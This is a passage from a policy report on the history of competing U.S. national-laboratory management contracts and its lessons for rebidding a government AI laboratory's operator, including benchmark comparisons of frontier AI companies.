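Until the 1990s, the department extended contracts by default unless it expected a competition to bring a meaningful improvement. In the 57 years before the commission reported, the department and its predecessors opened the contracts for only eight of 18 laboratories to competition. They did so when a laboratory's mission changed, or when the incumbent performed badly or wanted to leave.

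Congress made open competition the norm for federal purchasing in 1984, with seven exceptions, one of which allows an agency to preserve a research capability at a federally funded research and development center. The Department of Energy adopted the same norm for its management and operating contracts in 1997. Starting in fiscal year 1998, Congress also required the Secretary of Energy to personally approve any waiver of competition and to notify the relevant subcommittees 60 days before awarding a contract without competition. Energy Secretary Chu's 2009 policy kept this approach.

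Although officials must justify extending a contract without competition, the FAR's test for replacing an incumbent favors keeping it. The test is whether a change would meaningfully improve performance or cost, and grounds for expecting an improvement are hard to find before anyone else has made an offer.

The commission thought the department should keep competition a real possibility at every laboratory. It argued mainly that the chance of losing a contract produces discipline "in ways simply not inspired by oversight alone". It had reason to doubt the oversight, since the department in practice used only the top two of its five performance ratings and had embarrassed itself by giving high marks to laboratories where serious problems later came to light. Staff in the local offices that drafted the ratings often stayed at one site for years and built close ties with the people they judged.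 An official in a single weapons directorate at Livermore listed 116 reviews he had taken part in during one year, yet the commission found that such reviews did not consistently inform the decision to extend a contract or open it to competition.

There were also strong arguments against routine competition. Former laboratory directors told the commission that announcing a contest unsettled staff and could lead talented scientists to leave. The managers then spent their time on the bid, and if they lost, the handover disrupted work again. Critics outside the commission argued that the threat of a contest was incompatible with the idea of an FFRDC, which depends on a long relationship.

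As a compromise, the commission proposed making the length of a contract depend on results. High-level officials would score each laboratory every year. An operator that had not improved after three years would receive a warning, and would face a competition if the next two years were no better. An outstanding operator could earn yearly extensions until its contract reached 20 years. Before each renewal, the department would publish a request for information asking whether anyone else thought they could do the job better. The commission also proposed grants of up to $2 million to help non-profit finalists prepare their bids.

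Where the incumbent owned the land, the commission wanted the department to plan ahead so that it could still change operators, for instance by negotiating a lease or an option to buy. The same advice would apply to a government that rented its computer chips from its AI operator.

### Fermilab and Jefferson Laboratory

Since 2024 the Office of Science has held contests for two of its laboratories. Both had drawn a single offer in 2006.

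One was Fermilab, the particle-physics laboratory near Chicago. The Universities Research Association (URA), a consortium of universities, had managed it since 1967, and the University of Chicago had become its partner after the 2006 contest. McKenzie (2024), in *Competition Open for Fermilab Operations Contract*, reported that by the time the department invited new proposals, costs had risen sharply on the laboratory's main neutrino project and a serious injury to a worker had delayed an accelerator upgrade. The department had given the laboratory's operations low marks in 2021, and in July 2024 a group of staff whistleblowers claimed that Fermilab was "doomed" without a change of management.

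If a weak record attracts rival bidders, Fermilab's operator should have faced some. The Department of Energy's *Expressions of Interest* (2023) listed four organisations that wanted to lead a bid. Two were URA and the University of Chicago. The others were Associated Universities, Inc., which runs observatories for the National Science Foundation, and the nuclear engineering company Atkins Nuclear Secured. The list includes only organisations that agreed to appear on it, and they may not all have submitted bids.

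On 30 September 2024 the Department of Energy gave the Fermilab contract to Fermi Forward Discovery Group, whose four members are the University of Chicago, URA and two companies, Amentum and Longenecker & Associates (Department of Energy, 2024). According to Physics World's *US Department of Energy announces new Fermilab contractor*, the department would not disclose how many bids it had received, and the whistleblowers complained that it had chosen the status quo. The university's president argued that the two companies would strengthen project management, operations and safety. The contest may therefore have changed the operator without replacing the parent organisations that controlled it.

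The other contest was for the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility (Jefferson Laboratory), a nuclear-physics laboratory in Virginia with about 759 employees. The Southeastern Universities Research Association (SURA) had long run it, since 2006 through a joint company, Jefferson Science Associates. By GAO's count, the winning team made the only offer. The Department of Energy's *Jefferson Lab Contract to be Awarded to Jefferson Science Associates, LLC* (2006) quoted the head of the Office of Science as saying that the department had chosen the team it believed "best equipped" to lead the laboratory.

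Janney (2026), in *DOE awards $1.8B contract to LLC to manage Jefferson Lab*, reported that the department began a new competition in February 2024, asked for proposals that July and planned to choose a winner in early March 2025. It cancelled the competition on 28 February 2025, saying only that "key elements" of the request did not match priorities in President Trump's executive orders, without specifying which ones. With the old contract due to expire in May, the Energy Secretary extended it for 12 months.

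By then, any bidders had probably paid to prepare proposals and got nothing for them. The incumbent gained another year without having to win a competition, because someone had to run the laboratory in the meantime. A government that wants rivals to prepare expensive bids for an AI laboratory would need to show that it completes its competitions.

The department tried again in 2025 and drew wider interest than it had at Fermilab. The organisations that wanted to lead a bid included SURA, the government contractors Peraton and Guidehouse, and a joint venture between Associated Universities and MITRE, a non-profit that runs several FFRDCs, according to the Department of Energy's *Expressions of Interest* (2025). Leidos and HII, two large contractors not on that list, sent people to a briefing for bidders in August, according to the department's *Pre-Proposal Conference Attendee List* (2025).

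HigherGov's *89243126CSC000213* (2026), a contract record that draws on federal purchasing data, lists three bids to run Jefferson Lab. This is the only public figure. If it is right, the Office of Science had at last found rivals for an incumbent at one of its laboratories, though the rivals lost. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards New Contract* (2026) announced on 31 March that the winner was SURATech, which consists of SURA and Virginia Tech, with four companies as major subcontractors. The contract runs for five years from June 2026 and can be extended to 20. Janney (2026), in *New details emerge on Jefferson Lab transition in June*, reported that the laboratory's director, Jens Dilling, kept his job.

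The Department of Energy's *M&O Contract Competitions* lists no other science contest announced since. According to GAO's dates, the last possible contract extensions ran out in 2025 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and in 2026 at Ames and Argonne. None of the three laboratories is listed there, which suggests that the Office of Science kept their operators without a contest.

### Wins and losses since 2005

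The table covers the contests for Office of Science laboratories that have led to an award since 2005. The numbers of offers come from GAO's 2016 list, except in the last two rows.

| Laboratory | Year of award | Offers | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley | 2005 | 1 | University of California, the incumbent |
| Ames | 2006 | 1 | Iowa State University, the incumbent |
| Argonne | 2006 | 1 | A company tied to the University of Chicago, the incumbent |
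| Fermilab | 2006 | 1 | URA, the incumbent, with the University of Chicago |
| Jefferson | 2006 | 1 | SURA, the incumbent, with a company as partner |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | 2009 | 1 | Princeton University, the incumbent |
| Brookhaven | 2014 | 1 | Brookhaven Science Associates, the incumbent |
| Fermilab | 2024 | Not disclosed | The incumbent's two parents, with two companies |
| Jefferson | 2026 | 3 | SURA, the incumbent's parent, with Virginia Tech |

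The incumbent or its parent was on the winning side in all nine contests. In seven of them, nobody else made an offer.

Incumbents at other sites have done much worse. In GAO's sample of 15 large contests, 12 had an incumbent and more than one offer, and teams with no incumbent member won seven of those 12. GAO did not separate M&O contracts from the rest, which were mostly for cleaning up nuclear sites. Its figure also does not show how many of the losing incumbents had tried to stay. But M&O operators can lose. New teams took over at Sandia, at the Nevada nuclear test site and at the Y-12 and Pantex weapons plants.

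Incumbents lost seven of 12 contests, but that rate overstates their risk of being replaced, because the department often avoids a contest when it is satisfied with the operator. Counting Brookhaven's unopposed win and the six contracts that the Office of Science extended in the same years, incumbents lost seven of 19, or 37%. The share would be lower still if other offices also extended large contracts. Even so, laboratory operators faced a far greater risk than the cable companies of the 1980s, which towns almost never replaced.

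### What would explain the missing rivals

The absence of rivals at the science laboratories could mean that incumbents have an unbeatable advantage, that they do good work nobody expects to improve on, or that the department prefers long relationships. Each explanation would imply something different about an AI laboratory.

A preference for long relationships explains why the department held so few contests before 1997. It explains the later record less well, because the department got only one offer for each of the seven science contracts it opened to competition between 2005 and 2014. Potential bidders may have thought the department meant to keep the incumbent anyway. If so, awarding a few contracts to outsiders would be the only way to change their minds.

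Office of Science officials told GAO that the reason was satisfaction with the operators. That explanation fits the laboratories' scientific reputation, but the ratings cannot confirm it because nearly every laboratory gets high marks. An incumbent can still feel pressure when it is the only bidder. At Brookhaven, the incumbent cut its fee and changed its leadership after learning that it would face a competition, although no rival submitted a bid. Neeman and Orosel predicted this kind of result.

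Incumbents do have an advantage at places such as SLAC, where the university owns the land. The M&O contract itself is not the source, since weapons-site incumbents with the same kind of contract have faced several offers and sometimes lost. A more likely cause is that few firms make a business of running physics laboratories. Nuclear sites attract more bids because engineering and defence companies have made a business of running them, and the same companies bid repeatedly, sometimes as partners and sometimes as opponents.

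With better data, researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing the number of rival bids for each laboratory with outside judgements of its work made before the department announced its decision. If satisfaction with the operator keeps rivals away, weak operators should attract more bids. Fermilab would be a useful case if the department published the number of bids.

At least five outsiders were interested in leading a bid for Jefferson Laboratory, but only three bids arrived, one of them from the incumbent's side. Interviews with the organisations that dropped out could also show whether cost, low fees or the incumbent's position put them off.

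If contests without an incumbent draw far more bidders, incumbents probably deter rivals. GAO's sample contained two such contests, and one drew nine offers, the most in the sample. But the department could hire several firms under that contract and hired all nine, so the bidders had less reason to fear losing.

The department's internal planning papers would be the best evidence of its motives, because planning teams have to set out the case for extending or competing each contract. GAO asked for these papers in its 2016 review but received them for only nine of the 22 contracts.

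For an AI laboratory, the number of available firms would matter most. GAO warned that a buyer with few suppliers risks poorer work, less innovation and easier coordination among suppliers. Some people in the industry call firms that team up in one contest and oppose each other in the next "competimates". GAO did not investigate whether any firms had colluded.

A government could find out cheaply whether AI companies would bid against one another. A company would spend far less answering the commission's request for information than preparing a full bid. An agency planning an AI laboratory could send such a request to every capable company before signing the first contract, and ask on what terms each would take over the site from a competitor.

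## What changed when national-laboratory contracts were rebid

Rebidding a laboratory contract is worthwhile only if the laboratory ends up better run or cheaper to run, and the Department of Energy has had doubts about that. In its 2009 policy, the department still preferred open competition but observed that contests were slow, disruptive and costly. It added that they did not necessarily attract much competition, bring in a substantially new operator, save money or improve the work, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2015).

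In 2013 Congress began requiring the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, to report on the costs and benefits of competitions for the contracts to run its sites. PolicyRisk's *Cost-benefit Analyses for Competition of Management and Operating Contracts* gives the current text of the rule, 50 U.S.C. 2787. NNSA must explain what it expects to save and on what assumptions, what the competition and the handover cost, whether work suffered, and what else should improve. GAO has reviewed the reports, which makes the weapons sites the best-documented cases. The rule doesn't cover the science laboratories, so Brookhaven's competition is much less well documented.

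### Los Alamos in 2006

The University of California had run Los Alamos alone since 1943. By the early 2000s the laboratory had suffered several security incidents, and GAO reported in 2004 that its controls over purchasing, staff payment cards and property were also weak. The Department of Energy opened the contract to competition in May 2005. To attract industrial companies, NNSA raised the fee from less than $10 million a year to about $60 million, according to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013).

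In December 2005 the department chose Los Alamos National Security, a company owned by Bechtel, two other engineering firms and the University of California itself. The company beat a team led by Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas.

The handover of Los Alamos to a new operator took about five months and cost about $13 million, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Contract Transition Activities at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2007). Apart from $22,335 in doubtful travel claims, the auditors found no sign that the department had mismanaged it. During those months the new operator inspected the site and listed 58 existing problems to correct, in areas from fire protection to cyber security. One clean-up project would cost an estimated $1.7 billion. A change of operator can bring out faults that routine reports leave out, because a newcomer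 wants them on record before it becomes responsible for them, while an incumbent that lists them is criticising itself.

Employees who took jobs with the new company moved to its pension plans, while people who had already retired or left stayed in the University of California's plan. The National Research Council found that many staff thought the new contract had left them worse off. Few resigned, however. One senior scientist put turnover at about 4% a year, and by 2011 the laboratory had more postdoctoral researchers than ever.

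Running the laboratory became more expensive. The new operator told the auditors that its expenses would be about $176 million higher than the university's. The National Research Council put the increase at about $140 million a year, or about 7% of the laboratory's roughly $2 billion budget. Of that $140 million, the fee accounted for $40 million to $50 million, pensions for $30 million, and state and local taxes, from which the university had been exempt as a public body, for $65 million. The department did not raise the budget to match, so the operator planned to leave posts unfilled and spend less on travel, equipment and subcontractors.

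The public lost less than the laboratory did, because the taxes went to another level of government and the federal government saved large sums it had been paying outside the laboratory's budget. The higher fee is the clearest cost of attracting bidders.

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which the university had also run, went through the same change soon afterwards. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's commission had advised holding the two contests at different times so that every qualified bidder could take part. The department did so, yet the four organisations that had won Los Alamos also won Livermore, with Battelle as a fifth partner. Lobsenz reported in Defense Daily that Livermore's director told a Senate subcommittee that inflation and unexpected costs from the change had added $200 million in expenses and forced layoffs.

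The new operator at Los Alamos started badly. In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information, the latest in almost a decade of security incidents, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). NNSA graded the operator's fiscal year 2007 work in the 70% range, which GAO noted was too low for it to be considered for an extra contract year. The National Research Council's committee later judged that the weapons laboratories had strengthened safety and security enough that neither needed special attention, according to Lab Manager. In June 2013, however, Los Alamos shut down a nuclear facility to correct safety problems and did not resume work there until September 2016. In February 2014 a drum of waste packed by the laboratory burst in an underground store in New Mexico and contributed to the store's closure for nearly three years.

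### Los Alamos in 2018

The contract gave the company seven years and the chance to earn 13 more. Because the company missed its safety requirements from fiscal year 2012 to 2015, it failed to earn the later years, and the contract ended in 2018 instead of running until as late as 2026. Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported that the company also received less than half of its incentive fee after the drum burst. NNSA had therefore used its two main ways to penalize the company, withholding contract years and cutting the fee, and the company had much to lose from each.

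Four teams bid for the next Los Alamos contract. GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos* (2019) names Triad National Security as the winner. Its members are Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. None of the losing teams protested. The handover ran from July to October 2018, and NNSA reported no delay to the laboratory's work.

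The University of California has been part of every operator of Los Alamos since 1943, including the one that NNSA replaced over safety problems. Its industrial partners in that operator lost the contract, but the university stayed on with new partners. A company has less to fear from losing a rebid if it expects to return as part of another team, and an AI company with rare expertise could reasonably expect that. The government also benefits, because it keeps access to the expertise under new management.

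NNSA expected a lower fee to save $76.1 million over ten years. That is $7.6 million a year, about a sixth of what the government had added to the annual fee in the 2006 contest to bring in industrial managers. The 2018 contract went to a team of two universities and a non-profit.

Officials told GAO that better safety was a main reason for rebidding the contract, and they wrote a clause on safety culture into the new one. But NNSA's report to Congress listed benefits such as savings and more work for small businesses and did not include safety. Congress therefore had no stated target for judging the new operator's safety.

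### Sandia, Nevada, and the Y-12 and Pantex plants

Lockheed Martin or its predecessor had run Sandia, the engineering laboratory for nuclear weapons, since 1993, and the government had extended the contract several times without competition. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contracting* (2018), NNSA rebid the contract to get lower costs, better leadership and performance, and terms closer to those at its other laboratories. It received four offers, including one from the incumbent, and chose a Honeywell subsidiary that proposed the lowest cost and a smaller fee than the incumbent's. The handover took from January to April 2017.

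NNSA put the saving at about $16 million over the life of the contract and the cost of the competition and handover at about $11.3 million. The saving came at employees' expense, from cutting the staff bonus pool to 2.5% of payroll. GAO thought the saving could be considerably larger because the cut would recur every year, but NNSA did not want to promise savings it might not achieve. NNSA also left the lower fee out of its figure.

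NNSA could have extended the incumbent's contract at the Nevada nuclear test site for five years, but in May 2015 it chose to hold a competition to cut costs and tighten the terms. It received five offers. It awarded the contract in August 2016, then withdrew the award within the month because the winner had not told NNSA about a merger involving its parent company. After collecting revised offers, NNSA chose a team of Honeywell, Jacobs and Stoller Newport News in May 2017. Two bidders protested, then withdrew their protests. The old contract should have ended in September 2016, but the incumbent stayed fourteen months longer, until the end of November 2017.

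The new Nevada contract cut the maximum fee from 7% of the contract's value to 4.4%. NNSA estimated that this would save $112 million over ten years. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contracting* (2019) called the comparison unsound, because the department could have extended the old contract for no more than five years. Rebidding also let NNSA write a more detailed description of the work. Officials said the incumbent would probably have asked for more money to accept the same changes mid-contract.

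NNSA rebid the contracts for the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and the Pantex plant in Texas to merge them into one and save on duplicated management. In January 2013 it chose Consolidated Nuclear Security from three bidding teams for a contract worth more than $22 billion. Losing bidders protested three times. GAO, which rules on such disputes, partly upheld the first protest, and NNSA reviewed its decision but kept the same winner. The handover could not begin until March 2014, more than six years after planning had started.

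The winning bidder promised to save $3.27 billion over ten years. NNSA's own estimate was $1.15 billion, but it covered fewer kinds of savings. The company's figure counts each saving again in every later year, so a $327 million cut made in the first year and sustained would meet the whole target. NNSA judged some of the proposed cuts infeasible but held the company to the total and expected it to find replacements.

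This contract gave the operator unusually strong reasons to cut costs. To earn its first extension, it had to achieve at least 80% of the savings due by the end of the third year, and it could keep up to 35% of the savings that did not come from employee benefits. In some years it might earn more from savings than from doing the plants' work well. When GAO reported in 2015, NNSA still had no accounting system that could verify the savings. Officials said that without one they might have to rebid the contract after five years.

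A government might be tempted to pay an AI operator in the same way, because counting money is easier than judging research. At the weapons laboratories, the National Research Council found that 10% or less of the performance fee typically depended on the quality of science and engineering, but it found no evidence that managers had distorted research to earn the fee. It warned that a much larger fee, or criteria that discouraged experiments, could still do damage over time.

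### Brookhaven, where nobody else bid

The Office of Science considered the Brookhaven contest a success, although the incumbent was the only bidder and kept the contract. According to Office of Science documents that GAO cites, the incumbent changed its leaders and cut its fee after the decision to compete the contract. It also improved its plans for the laboratory's science and markedly improved safety.

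The lower fee is the most convincing part of this evidence. A company that is sure it will be the only bidder has no reason to lower its fee, so Brookhaven's operator presumably thought a rival might appear. The new leadership and better safety are harder to credit to the contest. A laboratory may replace its director or recover from a bad year for other reasons, and the officials who judged the contest a success worked in the office that had decided to hold it.

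This form of discipline depends on the incumbent not knowing who will bid. Many universities and contractors could in principle bid to run a physics laboratory. If only three or four AI companies could run a frontier laboratory, the incumbent might learn from public statements, or from staff who move between firms, that none of the others was interested, and the Brookhaven effect would then disappear.

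Unlike NNSA in its contests, the Office of Science also scored bidders on what they would contribute at no cost to the government, such as money, equipment, staff or intellectual property. An agency hiring an AI company could do the same, and a promise of intellectual property would matter far more in an AI contract than at Brookhaven.

### What the contests cost and what they promised

The table brings together the figures for the weapons sites from GAO's reviews, the inspector general's audit and the National Research Council.

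| Contest | Handover | Cost of contest or handover | Promised saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2006 | About 5 months | $13 million for the handover | None; costs rose by about $140 million a year |
| Y-12 and Pantex, 2014 | 4 months | $3.3 million in NNSA's report, which omitted more than $20 million for the handover | $3.27 billion over 10 years |
| Sandia, 2017 | 4 months | $11.3 million | $16 million |
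| Nevada, 2017 | About 4 months | GAO's review gives no total | $112 million over 10 years |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | 4 months | $14.8 million | $76 million over 10 years |

Changing operators at these sites was cheap. The 2018 contest at Los Alamos cost about 0.13% of what the government expected to spend there over the next five years. Even in its favourable case, the illustrative calculation of an incumbent's power assumed a switching cost of $250 million, at least ten times the cost of any contest in the table. The calculation also counted lost output, but NNSA reported none.

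The finding that no output was lost rests on limited evidence. For Y-12 and Pantex, NNSA relied largely on informal conversations with its own staff. For Sandia and Nevada, it checked safety incidents, security and the rate of deliveries, and for Los Alamos it used its annual evaluation of the operator. With these measures, NNSA would notice a serious breakdown but not a postponed experiment or the time managers spent on a bid, the kind of harm former laboratory directors had warned of.

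The savings are less certain than the costs. GAO completed its reviews within a year and a half of each new operator's arrival, too early to compare results with promises. NNSA sent its reports to Congress late, by three months for Y-12 and Pantex and by about a year for Nevada. GAO found that the Nevada report gave enough detail on only one of five required topics concerning costs, benefits and disruption. The Los Alamos report fully covered five of eight.

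The law also provides for a fuller GAO review, which compares actual savings, disruption and benefits with NNSA's estimates. GAO decides with the congressional defence committees whether to do this review, and must finish it within three years of NNSA submitting its report. The reporting rule covers contests through fiscal year 2032, so better evidence on rebidding may appear within a few years.

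### Would the laboratories have changed anyway?

No one can observe the same laboratory both with and without a rebid, and the department does not choose contracts for competition at random. In 2003 GAO listed poor performance among the department's main reasons for holding a contest. A laboratory that has just had its worst years will often improve whoever runs it, which makes rebidding look better than it is. At Los Alamos, rebidding could look worse than it is, because any new operator would have inherited the laboratory's old buildings and waste.

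The National Research Council's committee partly got around this problem by comparing the three weapons laboratories. When it visited, Sandia still had its old operator, and Los Alamos and Livermore had new ones. Staff at Los Alamos and Livermore blamed the new contracts for excessive paperwork and other obstacles to research. But the committee found many of the most serious problems at Sandia too, and concluded that the change of contract had not caused them. It attributed part of the trouble to declining trust between NNSA and all three laboratories.

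Publication counts don't clearly show whether the change of operator affected research output. Los Alamos produced 1,928 peer-reviewed papers in 2007 and 1,743 in 2009, but 2,079 in fiscal year 2011. Livermore's output of journal articles fell every year from 1,296 in 2005 to 910 in 2010. Livermore's decline began before the new operator took over, and layoffs followed the change, so the new operator's effect cannot be isolated from these figures.

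Comparing many laboratories over many years would be more reliable than studying them one at a time. The economists Jaffe and Lerner did this to study how the policy changes of the 1980s affected patenting at the department's laboratories. They found that the laboratories gradually caught up with research universities in patents per research dollar, without a fall in the patents' quality. A similar study could compare laboratories that changed operators with others that did not, but it would have few changes to study, and patents would be a poor measure of secret weapons work.

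### Why the handovers were easy

NNSA explained the smooth change of contractor at Nevada by saying that senior leaders leave but the vast majority of the workforce stays, along with the buildings, equipment and records. According to GAO's *Department of Energy*, employees hired before a new contract is awarded also keep their benefits or a substantial equivalent, which gives them less reason to leave. A rebid therefore mainly replaces the management team and resets the terms on which the government pays for it.

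In 11 of the 15 large contests that GAO reviewed in 2023, officials scored bidders on the senior people they proposed. They did not score technical approach in any of the five NNSA contests. Officials said they had dropped that criterion partly because it seldom revealed useful differences between offers. Every bidder would inherit the same scientists and machines, so their offers could differ in little besides the senior people.

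The new managers also had experience with this kind of work. Michael Anastasio, who became director of Los Alamos in 2006, came straight from running Livermore. The country had three weapons laboratories and several production plants, and companies such as Honeywell and Bechtel moved between them, so there were people who could take charge of a site in four or five months.

New managers can't fix every problem at a laboratory. The safety failures at Los Alamos came years after the 2006 contest brought in industrial firms at a much higher fee. The new leaders inherited the same workforce, habits and ageing facilities. Job security for the workforce has drawbacks as well as benefits when its habits are part of the problem.

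### If the researchers worked for an AI company

Some of these gains would carry over to a government-owned AI laboratory. Officials could still lower the fee and rewrite the terms by rebidding the contract, and a new operator would still inspect the site for faults. Short handovers and low turnover are much less likely, because both depended on who employed the experts and where else they could work.

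Unlike nuclear weapons designers, AI researchers have many other potential employers in the United States, and most pay more than the government. The National Research Council saw an early sign of this recruiting problem at Livermore. A manager who recruited computing staff there said that about 80% of candidates accepted his offers, down from 98%, and other staff mentioned competition from companies such as Google.

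If the AI company formed a separate business for the site and hired researchers into it, a handover could resemble the one at Los Alamos in 2006. Researchers would have a new employer and a different pension, and some would leave. Those who stayed would know the computing cluster, the training software and the reasons behind earlier decisions. The government would probably have to match rival companies' offers, because guaranteeing existing benefits would not keep people who could earn several times as much elsewhere.

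If the company had only lent its researchers, the new operator would have inherited the security guards, the electricians and the machines but would have needed its own scientists. Bidders' technical approaches would then have differed greatly, and officials would have had to judge them. The new team could have learned from the old one only if the outgoing company cooperated, and a company that had just lost to a competitor would have had little reason to help.

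Long contests would also do more harm in frontier AI than at the nuclear weapons sites. The two Los Alamos contests each took about 13 months from the opening of bidding to the new operator's first day. Nevada's took about two and a half years from the decision to compete, and the one for Y-12 and Pantex took more than six. Nuclear weapons change slowly enough for a site to carry on under an outgoing operator. AI companies replace their best models several times a year, and an operator that expected to lose would have little reason to assign its best researchers to the site during the contest.

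An agency could tell in advance which kind of handover to expect by asking whether each researcher the laboratory's results depended on worked for the site or for the parent company, and what job the parent would offer that person if the contract ended.

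## Where the know-how for frontier training sits and how fast it spreads

A new operator can read what others have published and hire people who know more, but it can't use a rival's software and models without permission. The mix of these three kinds of know-how differs between parts of frontier training.

### The parts of the work

Frontier training starts with data. Engineers collect text, computer code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to include. They add material they have bought or generated, such as worked solutions by experts. Researchers have published the general techniques, but the companies keep their exact mixtures secret. An outgoing operator could easily hand over the resulting files if it had to. Data from customers would be harder to replace. jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier company for several years, points out in *Can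 You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that people who use a popular product produce training material for its next version. A government laboratory without a public product would not get this material.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns over weeks or months to predict the next piece of text. A full run costs too much to repeat, so researchers experiment on small models and extrapolate. Papers describe how results generally change with model size, but they help less when a run goes wrong. According to jhallard, even the leading companies have no reliable recipe. Some experiments work for reasons nobody can explain, and a run that looked promising can disappoint. The know-how is mostly judgement about which small-model results to trust, and relatively few people have it.

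In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person marks the attempts, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. The basic method is public, but companies differ in their tasks and marking programs, which are software that each company owns. A new operator could buy substitutes from the industry of suppliers that has grown up to make them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), a test of the newest models for the research firm SemiAnalysis, used 206 tasks written by 14 specialist suppliers.

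Running the computing cluster is the part of frontier training that most resembles work at a national laboratory. Many thousands of chips must work in step, and one failure can stall them all, so engineers write software that finds faults, saves progress and restarts the run. If the site employed these engineers, most of what they knew would stay when the operator left. The choice of chips could still create lock-in. Google designs its own, and software written for them doesn't run unchanged on Nvidia's. A government that filled its laboratory with Google's chips would give Google an advantage at every rebid, although Anthropic also trains on them.

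The remaining part is evaluation and safety work, which means finding out what a model can do, checking that it behaves as intended and training it to refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders know more about this than about any other part, because independent evaluators publish many of their methods. One evaluator, the non-profit METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A government could build up this expertise itself, and would need it anyway to judge the operator.

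### How many companies there are and how close they stand

The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 models set a new record on it. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. The top score rose by about 14 points a year, so a gap of five points equals roughly four months of progress.

The table uses this rate to turn gaps into months. It shows each company's best score in the data that Epoch used on 1 September 2026.

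| Company | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | Less than 1 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro, August version | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |
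| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 | 11 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 19.4 | 17 |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 | 17 |

Epoch's margins of error are two or three points either way, so the true order from Moonshot down to Meta could be quite different. The only Amazon model in the data dates from December 2024, which is too old to show where Amazon stands now. Mistral has since released a larger model, Mistral Large 4.

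A general score can also hide large differences in particular kinds of work. *DAYJOB*, published by the data company Surge AI, tested late-2026 models on tax work. Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Mistral Large 4 passed none of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6%, and the best model passed only 10.8%. New models from Meta and xAI did slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is one vendor's narrow test, but it suggests that some companies that look four or five months behind are further behind on work they haven't prepared for.

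The table was out of date within weeks. Google's best score rose from 157 in early September to 166 in October, three points behind the leaders, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Google's position swung even more sharply on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 4 September it ranked Google seventh among AI developers, behind developers including Meta, xAI, Moonshot and Z.ai (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By 28 October Google had the top model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later its newest model was third, behind one each from OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

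In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised Epoch's record from 169 to 174, while Epoch's trend line pointed to about 168 for that month (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched it. At face value, the record rose 11.5 points in the five months from June, twice the usual pace. Part of that rise may come from rescoring, since Epoch first gave GPT-6 Astra 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*) and later 169. If the faster pace is real and lasts, five points will soon represent about two months of progress. Meta and xAI may also have fallen further behind than the table shows, because the record rose so much after August.

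A ranking made when a contest opens would be a poor guide to who could do the work when it closes. Each Los Alamos contest took 13 months. At the usual rate, the top score would rise about 15 points in that time, more than the gap between Anthropic and Thinking Machines. In the formula for an incumbent's power, the months lost in a handover would often matter more than the difference between one leading company and the next.

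Individual models also hold the lead for less time than they used to. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record for about a year from March 2023, and that no later model had held it for much more than three months by July 2026. A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models, because companies often beat their own records. OpenAI held first place for seven months in 2025 with four successive models, and then for another six months until Anthropic overtook it in June 2026. An incumbent at a public laboratory could likewise stay ahead through several generations of models, even if rivals soon caught up with each one.

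### What spreads know-how

Reasoning models are the clearest measure of how fast a new method spreads. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to make the model work through a problem at length before answering, but did not publish the details. Four months later, DeepSeek released a model that scored higher and described its method in a paper. Google released a reasoning model the next day, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. No other company matched GPT-4 for almost a year, and that model depended more on a very large and expensive training run. Once rivals know that an idea works, it seems to spread within months, faster than the ability to carry out a huge run.

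People carry much of this know-how from one company to another. California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, so a researcher there can leave one AI company and start at a competitor straight away, as jhallard notes. The researcher isn't allowed to take code or documents, but will remember which experiments failed.

Meta's case shows how far hiring can help a company catch up. In April 2025 its best model was 11.6 points behind the leader on Epoch's scale, or about ten months. Meta then rebuilt its AI organisation and hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them for tens of millions of dollars. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, was six points behind, about half the gap of a year earlier. The new researchers can't be credited with all of that improvement, because Meta also had more money and chips than almost any other company. jhallard considers the hiring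 a failure because Meta did not get back among the top American companies.

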